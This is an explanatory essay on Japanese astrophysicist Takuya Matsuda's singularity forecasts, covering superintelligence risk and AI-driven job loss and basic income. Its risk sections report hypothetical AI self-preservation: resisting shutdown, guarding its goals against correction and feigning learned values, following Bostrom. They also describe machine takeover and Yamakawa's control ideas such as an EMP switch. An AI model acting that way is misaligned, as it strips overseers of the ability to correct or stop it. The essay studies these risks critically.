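# Takuya Matsuda on the risks of superintelligence and AI's effects on society

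## Who Takuya Matsuda is and what he means by the singularity

Takuya Matsuda is a Japanese astrophysicist who, after retiring from his university chair, became one of Japan's best-known speakers and writers on the technological singularity. By that he means the time when artificial intelligence (AI) far surpasses human intelligence, after which nobody can predict the course of history. He took the idea and its famous date, 2045, mostly from the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. From 2012 onwards he explained it to the general public, engineers, security specialists and business people, and he spent much of that time on the risks. He warned that machines might come to rule or destroy humanity, that they might take most people's work, and that Japan might sink to the rank of a developing country if other nations reached the singularity first.

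Matsuda was born in Osaka in 1943 and received his doctorate from Kyoto University in 1970. He taught aeronautical engineering there until 1992, then moved to Kobe University as professor of earth and planetary sciences, retiring in 2006. The biography printed with the abstract of his 2015 CODE BLUE keynote, *The Singularity is Near*, lists his fields as cosmology, relativity, astrophysics, fluid dynamics and computer simulation. He has also headed the Astronomical Society of Japan and, as of 2015, was head of the association Japan Skeptics. He came to AI from outside the field, but his arguments reflect his experience of using computers for scientific work over decades as they kept getting faster.

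### What he wrote, and when

Most Japanese readers who know Matsuda's name know it from *2045年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), a small paperback published in January 2013 and subtitled "the day computers surpass humanity". The first chapter introduces the singularity through the films *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ghost in the Shell*. The next chapters cover supercomputers, interfaces between body and machine, and conscious AI. The later chapters already raise all three of his worries. The fifth is about the world after the singularity and includes a heading on whether the computer is friend or foe. The sixth is about unemployment. The last starts from *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's forecast of industrial collapse, and goes on to AI's effect on international affairs and the danger of its military use.

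Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015), a report by the advertising company Dentsu on a Tokyo conference, credited the book with pioneering serious popular discussion of the singularity in Japan and with spreading the phrase "2045 Problem". The magazine WIRED held the conference with official support from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and more than 600 people attended. According to the same report, the conference was inspired by the Singularity Salon, a series of meetings that Matsuda has run since 2015. In an undated column for Univ Journal, a paper for high schools and cram schools, he wrote that he wanted the meetings to bring together Japan's "petit geniuses", mostly young people, and start a technological revolution from Japan.

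Besides the book, Matsuda wrote several shorter texts. The earliest is a two-page museum essay of July 2012, *技術的特異点* ("Technological Singularity"). The fullest is a paper he gave to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind* (2014). In December of that year, the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan published his *Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence* (2014), a five-page review for working engineers. (The Japanese title is a pun, since "wonder" and "threat" are both pronounced *kyōi*.) He gave three talks in 2015. One was at a 35-seat café in Kobe, and the notice for it, Kobe University's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (2015), described a future that might be utopian or dystopian. The others were at the WIRED conference in September and at CODE BLUE, an information-security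 conference. In December 2017, Dentsu published Inoue, Saito and colleagues' *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?* (2017), a panel discussion in which Matsuda took part.

Matsuda's known views date from 2012 to 2017, before the chatbots of the 2020s, and he may have changed his mind about any of them. The next trace is the notice of a talk at Tohoku University on 29 October 2025, IDAC's *Just 5 Years Left Before Human history's Turning Point!?* (2025), which has a title but no abstract. Five years from 2025 is 2030, which is close to Kurzweil's date for human-level AI and well before 2045. A title with a question mark is not enough evidence that Matsuda has moved the singularity forward by fifteen years.

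### Three definitions in two years

Matsuda has defined "singularity" in slightly different ways. In the conference paper, he described it as the point where the abilities of computers far exceed those of humanity and history becomes unpredictable. A few months later, in the abstract of "Wonder and Horror", he set a more definite threshold, the point where the capacity of AI passes that of all human beings combined, and called an AI that capable a superintelligence. In the later CODE BLUE abstract, he defined a superintelligence as any AI that greatly surpasses human intelligence, and the singularity as the time when such a machine sets off exponential growth in science and technology and transforms society.

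A machine could meet some of these definitions and not others. It might be more intelligent than any single person but less intelligent than several billion people working together. It might also surpass all of them together without much changing for a while. A causal story connects the definitions, and the editors told it more clearly in their introduction to the magazine's 2015 special feature, *人類とICTの未来* ("The Future of Humanity and ICT"), than Matsuda did in his abstract. They wrote that people have imagined clever computers since childhood but tend to miss the next step, in which the machine applies its intelligence to science and solves seemingly insoluble problems within a few years. The editors thought this second step followed necessarily from the first. That seems too strong, because a very intelligent machine would still have to wait for drug trials to run and telescopes to be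 built. But without some version of this step, the singularity would only be the date when computers surpass human intelligence.

Matsuda also linked the singularity to resource limits, an argument closer to *The Limits to Growth* than to Silicon Valley. He opened both the 2012 essay and the 2014 paper by saying that the Earth cannot supply China and India if they come to live as Japan and the West do. In the paper he dismissed a sustainable society running on renewable energy as a pipe dream. He argued that industrial civilisation would either collapse by the end of the century, perhaps into a new stone age, or change fundamentally, with people turning into something superhuman. The singularity is the border between the present and that second outcome. His support for this was the general remark that the universe and human society are dynamic systems and never settle into a steady state,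 which is very weak evidence about energy or minerals. The framing still matters, because someone who believes it won't expect the world to stay as it is if superintelligence isn't built.

### Capable and conscious

Two distinctions run through everything Matsuda says about AI, and early on he ran them together.

Matsuda classifies AI by its range and by whether it is conscious. Narrow AI does a particular job, such as playing chess, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do about as wide a range of tasks as a human can. According to CODE BLUE in 2015, he thought that only narrow AI existed so far, that it would nonetheless cause unemployment, and that AGI would have a far larger effect. He calls AI "strong" if it is conscious and "weak" if it is not. He borrowed these terms from the American philosopher John Searle and noted that Searle doubted an AI could be conscious at all.

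In the 2014 paper Matsuda treated these as one distinction under two names, so that a general AI was by definition conscious. His test for consciousness was the Turing test, proposed by the British mathematician Alan Turing, in which a person converses with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a human or a machine. If the person cannot tell, Matsuda wrote, we take the machine to be conscious. This is shaky because the test measures conversation, and Searle disputed that good conversation shows a mind behind it. Matsuda's own example illustrates the problem. He said that Samantha, the voice-only AI with whom the hero of the film *Her* falls in love, behaves *as if* she were conscious, and he thought something at that level quite possible in about fifteen years. But a machine could do everything Samantha does without settling whether it is conscious.

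By 2017 he had separated the two. In the discussion with Inoue and colleagues he listed strong and weak AI as one classification and specialised and general AI as another. "Weak", he said, does not mean poor performance. He said people fear the conscious machine of *The Terminator*, but stressed that a singularity brought about by AI without consciousness would still change the world. This is an improvement on the 2014 scheme, which let a reader who thinks machine consciousness impossible dismiss AGI too, along with most of the dangers. The new scheme rules out that dismissal, since a machine doesn't need to be conscious to take someone's job or win a war.

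### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Matsuda uses Kurzweil's timetable, in which AI reaches human level around 2029 and the singularity follows around 2045. He called the years before 2045 the "Pre-Singularity".

The argument starts from Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, that the number of components on a chip doubles every one or two years. Jovan Reboredo, who teaches at Singularity University in California, used a standard illustration at the 2017 panel with Inoue and colleagues to show why doubling is easy to underestimate. Thirty steps of one metre take you thirty metres, but if each step is twice as long as the last, thirty steps take you around the Earth about 26 times. From 2015 to 2045, computer capacity would grow by a factor of about 33,000 if it doubled every two years, and by a factor of about a billion if it doubled every year.

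Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" holds that many technologies, not only chips, improve exponentially. In the 2014 paper, Matsuda described the law as extending to the evolution of the universe. Two charts in his 2012 essay illustrate it. One plots the calculations per second that 1,000 dollars would buy between 1900 and 2000, on a scale from a millionth to ten billion. It begins half a century before the integrated circuit, so the trend isn't limited to chips. The other plots major turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology against the time that passed before the next one. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present. Matsuda wrote in the caption that if the line continues, new innovations will arrive every few minutes or seconds by the middle of this century.

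The first chart is decent evidence about the price of computing. The second is much weaker, because somebody has to decide what counts as a turning point, and recent events look bigger and closer together to people living through them. Neither chart shows that more computing power leads to intelligence. Matsuda evidently saw this at least in part. In 2017 he told the panel that AGI would be extremely difficult and would require deciphering a "master algorithm" of the human cerebral cortex. The price of chips doesn't determine when someone will make that kind of discovery.

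Matsuda was also loose, or at least inconsistent, about dates. In 2012 he reported that Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the mid-2020s. Two years later he gave the date as 2029 and advised against taking the year too strictly. In the 2014 paper, 2029 is when AI becomes conscious, but in the 2015 abstract it is when AI's ability reaches that of a human. His timetable was also early compared with other forecasts of the time. Dentsu-ho reported that at the WIRED conference where Matsuda gave these dates, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel cited median expert forecasts of 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence, though Goertzel himself expected a shorter gap between the two. In the CODE BLUE abstract, Matsuda was bolder than Kurzweil and raised the possibility of a singularity starting in Japan in the 2020s.

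### Two routes to superintelligence

In texts from 2012 and 2014, Matsuda described two ways a superhuman intelligence might arise, either as a machine or as a human joined to a computer. In the 2014 paper he called the second "intelligence amplification" and thought it possible sooner, because conscious AI was still some way off.

Matsuda's most concrete suggestions for the machine route are in the 2014 paper. He took as a model HAL 9000, the computer in *2001*, which began as ignorant as a baby and learned through education. He thought a real AI should also have a body, either a robot's or a simulated one in a virtual world, so that it could learn as infants do, by crawling about and putting things in their mouths. In his view, machines already had plenty of facts but lacked a sense of beauty, emotion and values, and values would have to form in dialogue with whoever raised the machine.

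Intelligence amplification, by contrast, had in his view already begun. People moved part of their memory into books long ago, and later let search engines and calculators do some of their thinking. In 2014 he expected smartphones to give way to smart glasses or contact lenses that would display a virtual secretary and overlay information on whatever the wearer was looking at. He reasoned that computers were far better than people at calculation and memory but bad at pattern recognition and intuition, so a person and a computer together would outperform either alone. He cited chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion in 1997 but the strongest player, he reported, was now a team of human and computer. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing. If the same happens in other kinds of thinking, his argument for pairing people with computers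 will no longer hold.

Smart glasses are also a long way from superintelligence. Kurzweil expects nanobots, robots about the size of molecules, to close the gap by entering the bloodstream and linking the brain to external computers. By mid-century, according to the forecast Matsuda relayed in 2012, human intelligence amplified in this way would be more than a trillion times that of all humanity today. Matsuda called such predictions "ultra-optimistic" and did not say in the essay whether he believed them. Kurzweil is calm about conscious machines because he expects people to merge with them, which would leave no separate party to be an enemy. But if machines become superintelligent before that merger happens, people will face a superintelligence that they are not part of.

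## Would superintelligence escape human control or destroy humanity?

Matsuda's first known warning about machines escaping control concerned military drones. In the 2012 museum essay, he asked whether the future would be Kurzweil's ultra-optimistic one or the ultra-pessimistic one of *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*, in which AI rules humanity. He left the question open and turned to the drones the United States was then flying over Afghanistan and Pakistan. People still piloted them, but he reported research on drones that would fly themselves, refuel automatically and issue their own orders to fire, and on nuclear engines that would keep them in the air for months. He wrote that people would have no way to resist if robots like these rebelled, and called this a dangerous sign.

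The details about fuel matter because an air force that loses control of an ordinary drone can wait for it to run out, which won't work with one that refuels itself or flies for months. Still, somebody has to load the missiles and make the spare parts, so "no way to resist" is too strong. Matsuda also gave no reason why a drone would rebel. Letting a computer decide when to fire makes the drone more dangerous, but doesn't explain why it would turn against its operators.

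Two years later, in the 2014 conference paper, Matsuda wrote about malfunction instead. He described two guesses about life after the singularity. In Kurzweil's, people, or some of them, upload their minds to computers and become immortal in a simulated world. Matsuda noted that *The Matrix* depicts life in a simulation more gloomily. In the other guess, computers rule people or wipe them out. To support this second guess, he pointed out that the US military was rapidly developing drones and combat robots. He wrote that it was in effect building Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in *The Terminator*, and that nothing guaranteed Skynet would not malfunction.

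Malfunction is much easier to believe in than rebellion, because software fails all the time without wanting anything, but it is also a smaller danger. A faulty weapon could kill a great many people, and its owners would then try to shut it down. To cause extinction, the system would have to be clever enough to keep going despite their efforts and have some reason to do so. Matsuda didn't explain how a faulty system would meet those conditions.

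He also reported the more extreme view of Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher. De Garis predicted that in the second half of this century people would be able to build "godlike machines" a trillion times a trillion times more intelligent than a human. He expected these machines to destroy humanity and then create new universes. Matsuda, a cosmologist, wrote that some cosmologists think our universe arose from a fluctuation of the vacuum, so with enough energy somebody could in principle make another one. He did not examine the claim that the machines would destroy humanity. De Garis's estimate of their intelligence concerns how much they could do and doesn't help predict what they would try to do. Matsuda had already covered de Garis's ideas in *2045年問題*, which has a heading on "Terrans" and "Cosmists", de Garis's names for people who oppose building such machines and people who want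 to build them anyway.

### Coexistence, and a survey of experts

In 2015 Matsuda called coexistence between people and superintelligence the realistic outcome. His undated column for Univ Journal gives some idea of a good version of this. Machines would do the work that slaves did in the ancient world, and people would live like the citizens of Greece and Rome, enjoying learning, sports and hobbies. This only works if the machines go on serving people far less intelligent than they are, and the comparison with slaves is awkward because Roman slaves revolted several times.

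On a 2015 slide, Matsuda wrote that specialists disagree about the threat, and he gave figures for how they expected things to turn out: 20% very good, 40% good, 15% neutral, 15% bad and 10% very bad. The bad outcomes total 25%, which is a lot if they include extinction.

The figures come from a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. They reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and Bostrom also used them in *Superintelligence* (2014), his influential book on the dangers. The survey went to four groups: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 170 people who replied, more than 40% came from the AGI conferences, whose attendees probably already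 took the idea seriously. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the overall response rate was 31%, and 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied.

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person would affect humanity in the long run. Each respondent divided 100% among five answers, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The worst answer was also labelled "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

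The percentages on Matsuda's slide are average probabilities. On average, the specialists gave a very good outcome a 20% chance and a very bad one a 10% chance, which is different from 20% of them expecting the first and 10% the second. The averages would be the same if every respondent had given identical answers, so they are no evidence that specialists disagreed. The specialists may well have disagreed, but only their individual answers would show it. The averages do show that the respondents as a group thought a bad outcome fairly likely.

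Matsuda's numbers also seem to describe only the most-cited authors. Their averages were 20, 40, 19, 13 and 8. Rounding these to the nearest five and cutting the neutral share to make the total 100 gives exactly the figures on his slide. Across all four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. There is a decent case for preferring the most-cited authors, who had less of a stake in AGI being important. But 29 people is a small sample, and an 8% chance of existential catastrophe is still alarming.

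The survey is limited evidence about takeover in particular, because a respondent who feared mass unemployment or a war fought with AI weapons would also have put probability on "bad". It also covered human-level machines and their eventual effects, while Matsuda was talking about superintelligence. Coexistence might still be the most likely outcome on these numbers, but "realistic" is a poor word for it because it makes the alternatives sound far-fetched.

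Matsuda also remarked that Elon Musk and Microsoft were investing in AI even as they warned about it. The famous warning associated with Microsoft came from its founder, Bill Gates, whom Dentsu-ho mentioned alongside the physicist Stephen Hawking in August 2015. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, noted that Musk had just donated 10 million dollars for research on keeping AI safe, of which 1.5 million would go to a centre led by Bostrom. At least some of Musk's money was therefore consistent with his warnings. People who think a technology is dangerous may also invest in it because they expect others to build it anyway, so their investments are weak evidence about how dangerous it is.

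### A danger that needs no rebellion

Bostrom's argument gives a reason, missing from Matsuda's story, why a machine would keep going while people tried to stop it. The argument begins with what Bostrom (2012) called the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, so it places few limits on what the goals are. Brundage gave the example of someone as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count blades of grass. Such a person is unlikely, but the idea is not contradictory, and the designers of an AI can combine knowledge, ways of thinking and goals that never occur together in humans.

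In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. The grass-counter can't count grass after somebody switches it off. It will also count more accurately with more cameras and computers, and it has no obvious point at which to stop, since it can always check the total again.

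If such a system became far more capable than people, it would have reasons to prevent them from switching it off and to take resources they need, and it might be able to do both. The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* illustrated the point about ability by comparing people with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand and use simple wooden tools, while people number several billion and have industry. Intelligence explains this difference much better than strength does. The guide also called the Terminator a misleading picture of the danger for this reason, since it is strong, armoured and hard to destroy but not extremely intelligent.

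Giving the machine a nicer goal doesn't obviously help. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI told to keep people "safe and happy" that seals everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. The AI follows its instructions perfectly, but they were the wrong instructions. This is one form of the control problem, which is how to get an AI to do what people intend when it is more capable than they are. Bostrom considered various solutions, including "oracles" that could only answer questions. According to Brundage, he found most of the intuitively appealing ones surprisingly dangerous.

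The argument has gaps. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and the builders of AI don't choose goals at random. To conclude that disaster is the default, one also has to believe that they will probably get the goals wrong in a way that matters. Some philosophers would reject the thesis itself. If there are moral truths, and if understanding them moves any sufficiently intelligent mind to act on them, then a superintelligence would be good whatever its builders did. But that theory of ethics is disputed, and relying on it would be risky. Another objection is that humans have competing wishes with no single final goal, and an AI might too. Such an AI could still have a motive to avoid being switched off.

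Other critics doubted that any one machine would get so far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more effort on a technology speeds it up much. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that complexity might stall AI at about the human level, though he has since become one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI. If Hanson is right, people would have more time and would face many AI systems instead of one, so it would be easier to recover from a mistake. But the systems could still have the wrong goals, and Brundage thought Bostrom's work on goals was useful even if no dominant superintelligence ever arises.

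Bostrom's machine neither rebels, as in the scenario Matsuda imagined in 2012, nor malfunctions, as in his 2014 scenario. It also doesn't need to be conscious. By the 2017 panel with Inoue and colleagues, Matsuda had separated capability from consciousness, but he still described the fear of machines dominating humanity as a fear of conscious machines. An unconscious machine could take control while pursuing a goal someone gave it, and someone who accepts Bostrom's argument would worry most about that machine.

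### Merging as protection

Kurzweil's hope that people will be safe because they merge with AI depends on who reaches superintelligence first. If amplified people do, they might keep control of whatever comes next. Bostrom included brain-machine links among the possible routes to superintelligence, but he thought AI the most plausible. Brundage explained that Bostrom saw enormous advantages in digital minds. People can copy software, edit it, and give it more memory and faster processors, but they can do very little of this to a brain. An AI built from scratch could therefore overtake a person with an implant, much as chess programs overtook the human-computer teams that Matsuda admired.

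Even if the merger works, either the brain keeps making the decisions or the computer does most of the thinking. In the first case, the pair can think no faster than the brain on anything important. In the second, the computer's goals matter a great deal, so the control problem remains, although a close connection might make it easier for people to notice that something was going wrong.

It would also protect only the people who merge. In 2017 Matsuda relayed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that people will merge with superintelligence and become a godlike "Homo Deus", and added that merging might be so expensive that only the rich and the elite could do it. Everyone else would then live alongside superintelligences with human motives. These include ambition and greed as well as kindness, so it isn't clear that the rest of humanity would be any safer.

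### Who brings up the machine

Matsuda thought an AI would get its values from whoever raised it. In the 2014 paper, he wrote that every AI will learn the same facts whoever builds it, but that values differ between peoples, countries and individuals. He thought an AI educated by Westerners would have Christian values and one educated by the Chinese would put China at the centre of the world, and that either would be bad for Japan. He concluded that Japan might need its own strong AI with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit", which would make the country's AI researchers important.

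The national stereotypes are crude. Westerners disagree about many things, including Christianity, and the same paper acknowledges that values vary between individuals. But part of the idea still holds. Developers now train chatbots on a lot of text to teach them language and facts, then train them further to shape how they behave. Whoever does this further training has real influence over what the chatbot will say about politics or religion.

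Matsuda was asking whose values the machine should have, and he assumed that the education would work. Western writers on the control problem have worried more about whether *any* chosen values can reliably be put into a machine. Parents' lessons build on what a child already has, such as a capacity for sympathy and a wish for their approval. If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI need not have any of this. What people value is a matter of fact, and Matsuda himself considers machines good at facts. An AI could therefore learn everything about Japanese ethics, pass every test on the subject, and still pursue a different goal.

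A mistake could also be hard to correct. One of the intermediate goals Bostrom describes is keeping one's present goals, because an agent that lets others change its goals is less likely to achieve them. A capable AI with slightly wrong values would therefore have a reason to resist further lessons, and perhaps to pretend that it had learned them.

Unless someone can instil values reliably, a Japanese AI would be about as dangerous to Japan as an American one. If someone can, Matsuda's question becomes urgent, but a separate AI for each nation isn't the only answer. Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Brundage thought the principle worthy but doubted that it improved much on earlier calls to build values into technology. The principle also leaves open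 who decides which ideals are widely shared, so Matsuda's worry about foreign values remains.

### Preparing to live without control

Hiroshi Yamakawa, from the same Japanese circle as Matsuda, starts from the assumption that control will fail. In 2015 he headed the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango and had helped start a study group on building AI modelled on the whole brain, an approach close to Matsuda's hope of deciphering the cortex. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), Yamakawa called for a new field of research on how humanity could survive alongside a superintelligence it cannot control as it wishes.

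He did not claim this was certain. Superintelligence might take more than a century, people might decide not to build it, or somebody might find a revolutionary way to control it. But he thought superintelligence was very likely to arrive, and that existing work on giving AI human values was useful but insufficient. He also accepted Bostrom's point about intermediate goals. A superintelligence that lasts will probably be one that looks after its own software and hardware, and it will probably put people second.

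The research would have three parts. The first is to study what superintelligences would want, including what use they might have for people and at what stage they would stop needing them. The second is to influence superintelligences, for example by using simulations of many interacting agents to learn how concern for others might develop. The third is to prepare people by spreading power so that no single AI can dominate, finding purposes other than work, and perhaps settling in space. Yamakawa conceded that moving to space might not protect people from a superintelligence that was actively trying to harm them.

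Yamakawa's view of coexistence is more careful than Matsuda's. Matsuda forecast it, while Yamakawa thinks people may fail to achieve it and should start working on it now. But his premise undermines some of his remedies. If people can influence a superintelligence enough to make it care about them, they have a good deal of control over it after all, and without that influence it's hard to see what the second part of the programme could accomplish. The best reply is probably that influence comes in degrees, and that people might shape a superintelligence's early development even if they can't command it later.

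Some of the proposals are also rather desperate. Yamakawa suggested considering a switch that would disable electronics worldwide with an electromagnetic pulse. He also raised the idea of deceiving the superintelligence into believing that humanity has various other ways to shut it down. He warned that such threats could destroy trust between the two sides. Another flaw in the bluff is that he published it on the internet, where a superintelligence could read it.

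## Lost jobs and who gets the wealth

In the 2014 paper, Matsuda wrote that the pressing effect of AI and robots on ordinary people would be technological unemployment, the British economist John Maynard Keynes's term for the loss of jobs to machines. Matsuda counted two earlier waves. The industrial revolution put weavers and farmers out of work, and industrial robots brought a second wave from the 1980s. He expected AI and better robots to cause a third.

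### Why the third wave would be worse

Google was then developing self-driving cars, and Matsuda thought they might put truck and taxi drivers out of work. But he expected the third wave to go beyond manual work and reach office workers of average ability, the "salarymen" of Japanese companies.

Matsuda granted that new jobs had replaced the old ones both times before, which is the usual reply to worries about lost jobs. But he said the third wave would be fast, and even if new jobs appeared, he didn't believe the people who had lost the old ones could easily learn the skills. His view has some historical support. In *汎用AI時代を福音に変える「美意識革命」のすすめ*, a policy paper on how Japan could turn AGI into good news, Kazuhiko Fuji (2017) noted that employment took thirty years or more to improve after the industrial revolution destroyed many jobs. That is most of a working life, so the new jobs came too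 late for many of the weavers.

Matsuda gave little evidence that the third wave would be fast. He cited a forecast that half of existing jobs would disappear by the 2030s, but didn't name the forecaster. The figure is close to a well-known 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who put about 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. They estimated which jobs machines could take over, but employers may be much slower to automate them.

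By 2016 Matsuda was gloomier. The Japan Times (2016), summarising an article in the weekly *Shukan Shincho*, reported that he expected an employment rate of roughly 10% in Japan after the singularity, made up of geniuses and menial workers. He gave cleaning as an example of menial work that would survive, because a robot vacuum cleaner can do floors but not desks, walls or ceilings. The limits of one existing product are weak evidence of what robots will be able to do after a singularity. The 10% figure may not be his own estimate. The economist Tomohiro Inoue, who later joined him on the 2017 panel, had published a magazine article in October 2015 with a title saying that only a tenth of the population would be able to work in thirty years.

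Inoue's argument about general intelligence is better than the one about speed. In *なぜ AI 時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？*, an article on the future of office work, Inoue (2025) pointed out that AI comes to resemble a person as engineers improve it, while a steam engine never does. Workers could change jobs in the past because human intelligence is general. The same person can play chess, tell a cat from a dog and do clerical work. When machines took over farming, people moved to factories, and later from factories to services. An AGI could do the next set of jobs too, so retraining faster wouldn't help displaced workers.

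That argument applies only once AI can do nearly everything, and Inoue himself thinks some office work will survive. He expects people to keep directing AI systems, because the systems know only the human tastes that someone has recorded as data. He suggested that an AI would struggle to invent the back-scratcher because it has never had an itch it couldn't reach. The example isn't very convincing, since people have written a great deal about itching.

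### Jobs so far

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also warned that AI could wipe out roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). Matsuda cited about the same fraction and date, but for all jobs, so Amodei's prediction covers far fewer jobs. Amodei knows what his company is building, though he also has a commercial interest in people thinking it very capable.

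Brynjolfsson and colleagues then looked for the effect in monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of assisting a person, and they remained when the economists left out technology firms. When the economists updated the study in August 2026, they still found the youngest workers worst affected, according to Slashdot's *AI Is Hitting Entry-Level Jobs Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* (2026).

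This is decent evidence for a small version of Amodei's warning, but Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a different method and found little sign of it. Their paper, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, uses the official American household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but don't count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

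Both results could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a restaurant instead is one fewer young programmer in the payroll records, but counts as employed in the household survey. If many young people are doing this, AI is already keeping them out of good jobs without making them unemployed.

Asking workers whether they have lost a job to AI also misses people who were never hired, although the payroll study suggests the damage may be in hiring. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) described a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, which would still be around five million people across the American workforce. About 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion.

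Call centres are a good test of Matsuda's forecast because they employ people of average ability for work that chatbots now do. So far, major American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home, but call-centre employment in the Philippines nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*.

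The growth abroad may be happening because AI makes it easier to hire people who speak another language. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. Earlier research found that automatic translation on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. AI might therefore create call-centre jobs in poorer countries for a while even as it removes them in richer ones.

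Inoue reported that Japan had about 0.32 openings per applicant for general clerical work but about five for construction work, and a serious shortage of care workers. He expects office workers to lose their jobs first because software is cheap and spreads at once, while robots cost money to buy, power and maintain. Displaced clerks could therefore find construction or care work for some years, if they were willing to do it.

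None of this looks like the loss of half of all jobs, but the 2030s are still ahead, and firms take years to reorganise around a new technology. Slow job losses and the start of rapid ones would look much the same in these figures. Inoue's argument is even harder to test in advance. He thinks people will keep finding other work until AI becomes general enough to do that work too, so both he and a sceptic would expect a fairly calm job market before then.

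### The Athenian picture

In the 2014 paper, Matsuda set out the case for welcoming automation, which is that robots raise productivity, goods become cheap, and people can live well without working. He called this the utopia that communists once dreamed of. He objected to a small number of people keeping the extra wealth for themselves under present capitalism, not to automation itself. He wrote that changing the social system would be extremely hard.

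In 2015, Matsuda described a much happier future. Robots would do the work that slaves did in ancient Athens, and the state would pay everyone a basic income, a regular payment whether or not they worked. In his column for University Journal, he called a similar life of leisure the path humanity should aim for, so he meant this future at least partly as a goal.

A basic income would let people without jobs eat, but the state would first have to tax the few people who had captured the wealth, which is the obstacle Matsuda named in 2014. The comparison with Athens leaves out this difficulty. Slaves gave leisure to the citizens who owned them, while a poor Athenian who owned none had to work for a living. If a few companies own all the robots, most people will own none, like the poor Athenian, and nobody will need their labour.

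Neither the 2014 paper nor the column explains how to get the owners to share. In the abstract of "Wonder and Horror", Matsuda announced an opinion on the political side of the singularity but didn't state it there. In the column, he predicted great economic turmoil and expected little from governments, bureaucrats and large corporations, which he compared to the shoguns and lords who were no help when the Tokugawa regime fell. He put his hopes in the young. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because the young may well start a technological revolution, but paying everyone in Japan every month is a job for a government.

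### Inoue's case for a basic income

Inoue worked out the economics that Matsuda left as a sketch. In today's economy, production needs both machines and workers, so buying more machines without more workers brings smaller and smaller gains. Inoue (2015), in *The Second Great Divergence*, asked what would happen if AGI could substitute perfectly for human labour. Output would then depend on machines alone:

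*Y* = *AK*

Output is *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines, including AI and robots, and *A* is how much each unit of machinery produces. Suppose people invest a share *s* of output in new machines, a share *δ* of the old ones wears out each year, and technology raises *A* at a rate *g*. Output then grows at the rate *sA* − *δ* + *g*, which increases as *A* rises. If people invest a fifth of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, technology improves by 2% a year and *A* starts at 0.3, the economy grows by 3% in the first year and by about 9% a year after 35 years.

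Meanwhile, in the model, the employment rate and workers' share of income both fall towards zero, and the share going to the owners of machines approaches 100%. This supports Matsuda's 2014 worry that enormous wealth would go to very few people. Inoue proposed a basic income for workers who own no capital.

The model leaves out land, energy and minerals, which should trouble Matsuda, who worries about resources. If any of these ran short, growth would slow and their owners would take a large part of the income. That would change who is rich but do little for workers. The assumption that machines replace workers "perfectly" matters more. If some valuable task still needed a person and machines made everything else cheap, that person might earn a great deal.

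Inoue's answer is that few people would get such work. On the 2017 panel, he named jobs requiring creativity, management and hospitality as ones that would be slow to disappear. He conceded in *Why Basic Income Is Essential in the AI Era* (2021) that new occupations would keep appearing, but said that most people in creative ones earn pocket money, with the largest group making 100,000 yen a year or less. He remarked that telling an unemployed person to become a YouTuber would probably make them angry. He also argued that ordinary welfare would break down because it depends on officials deciding who deserves help, and they couldn't do this for a large part of the population. Paying everyone a basic income avoids the need for those decisions.

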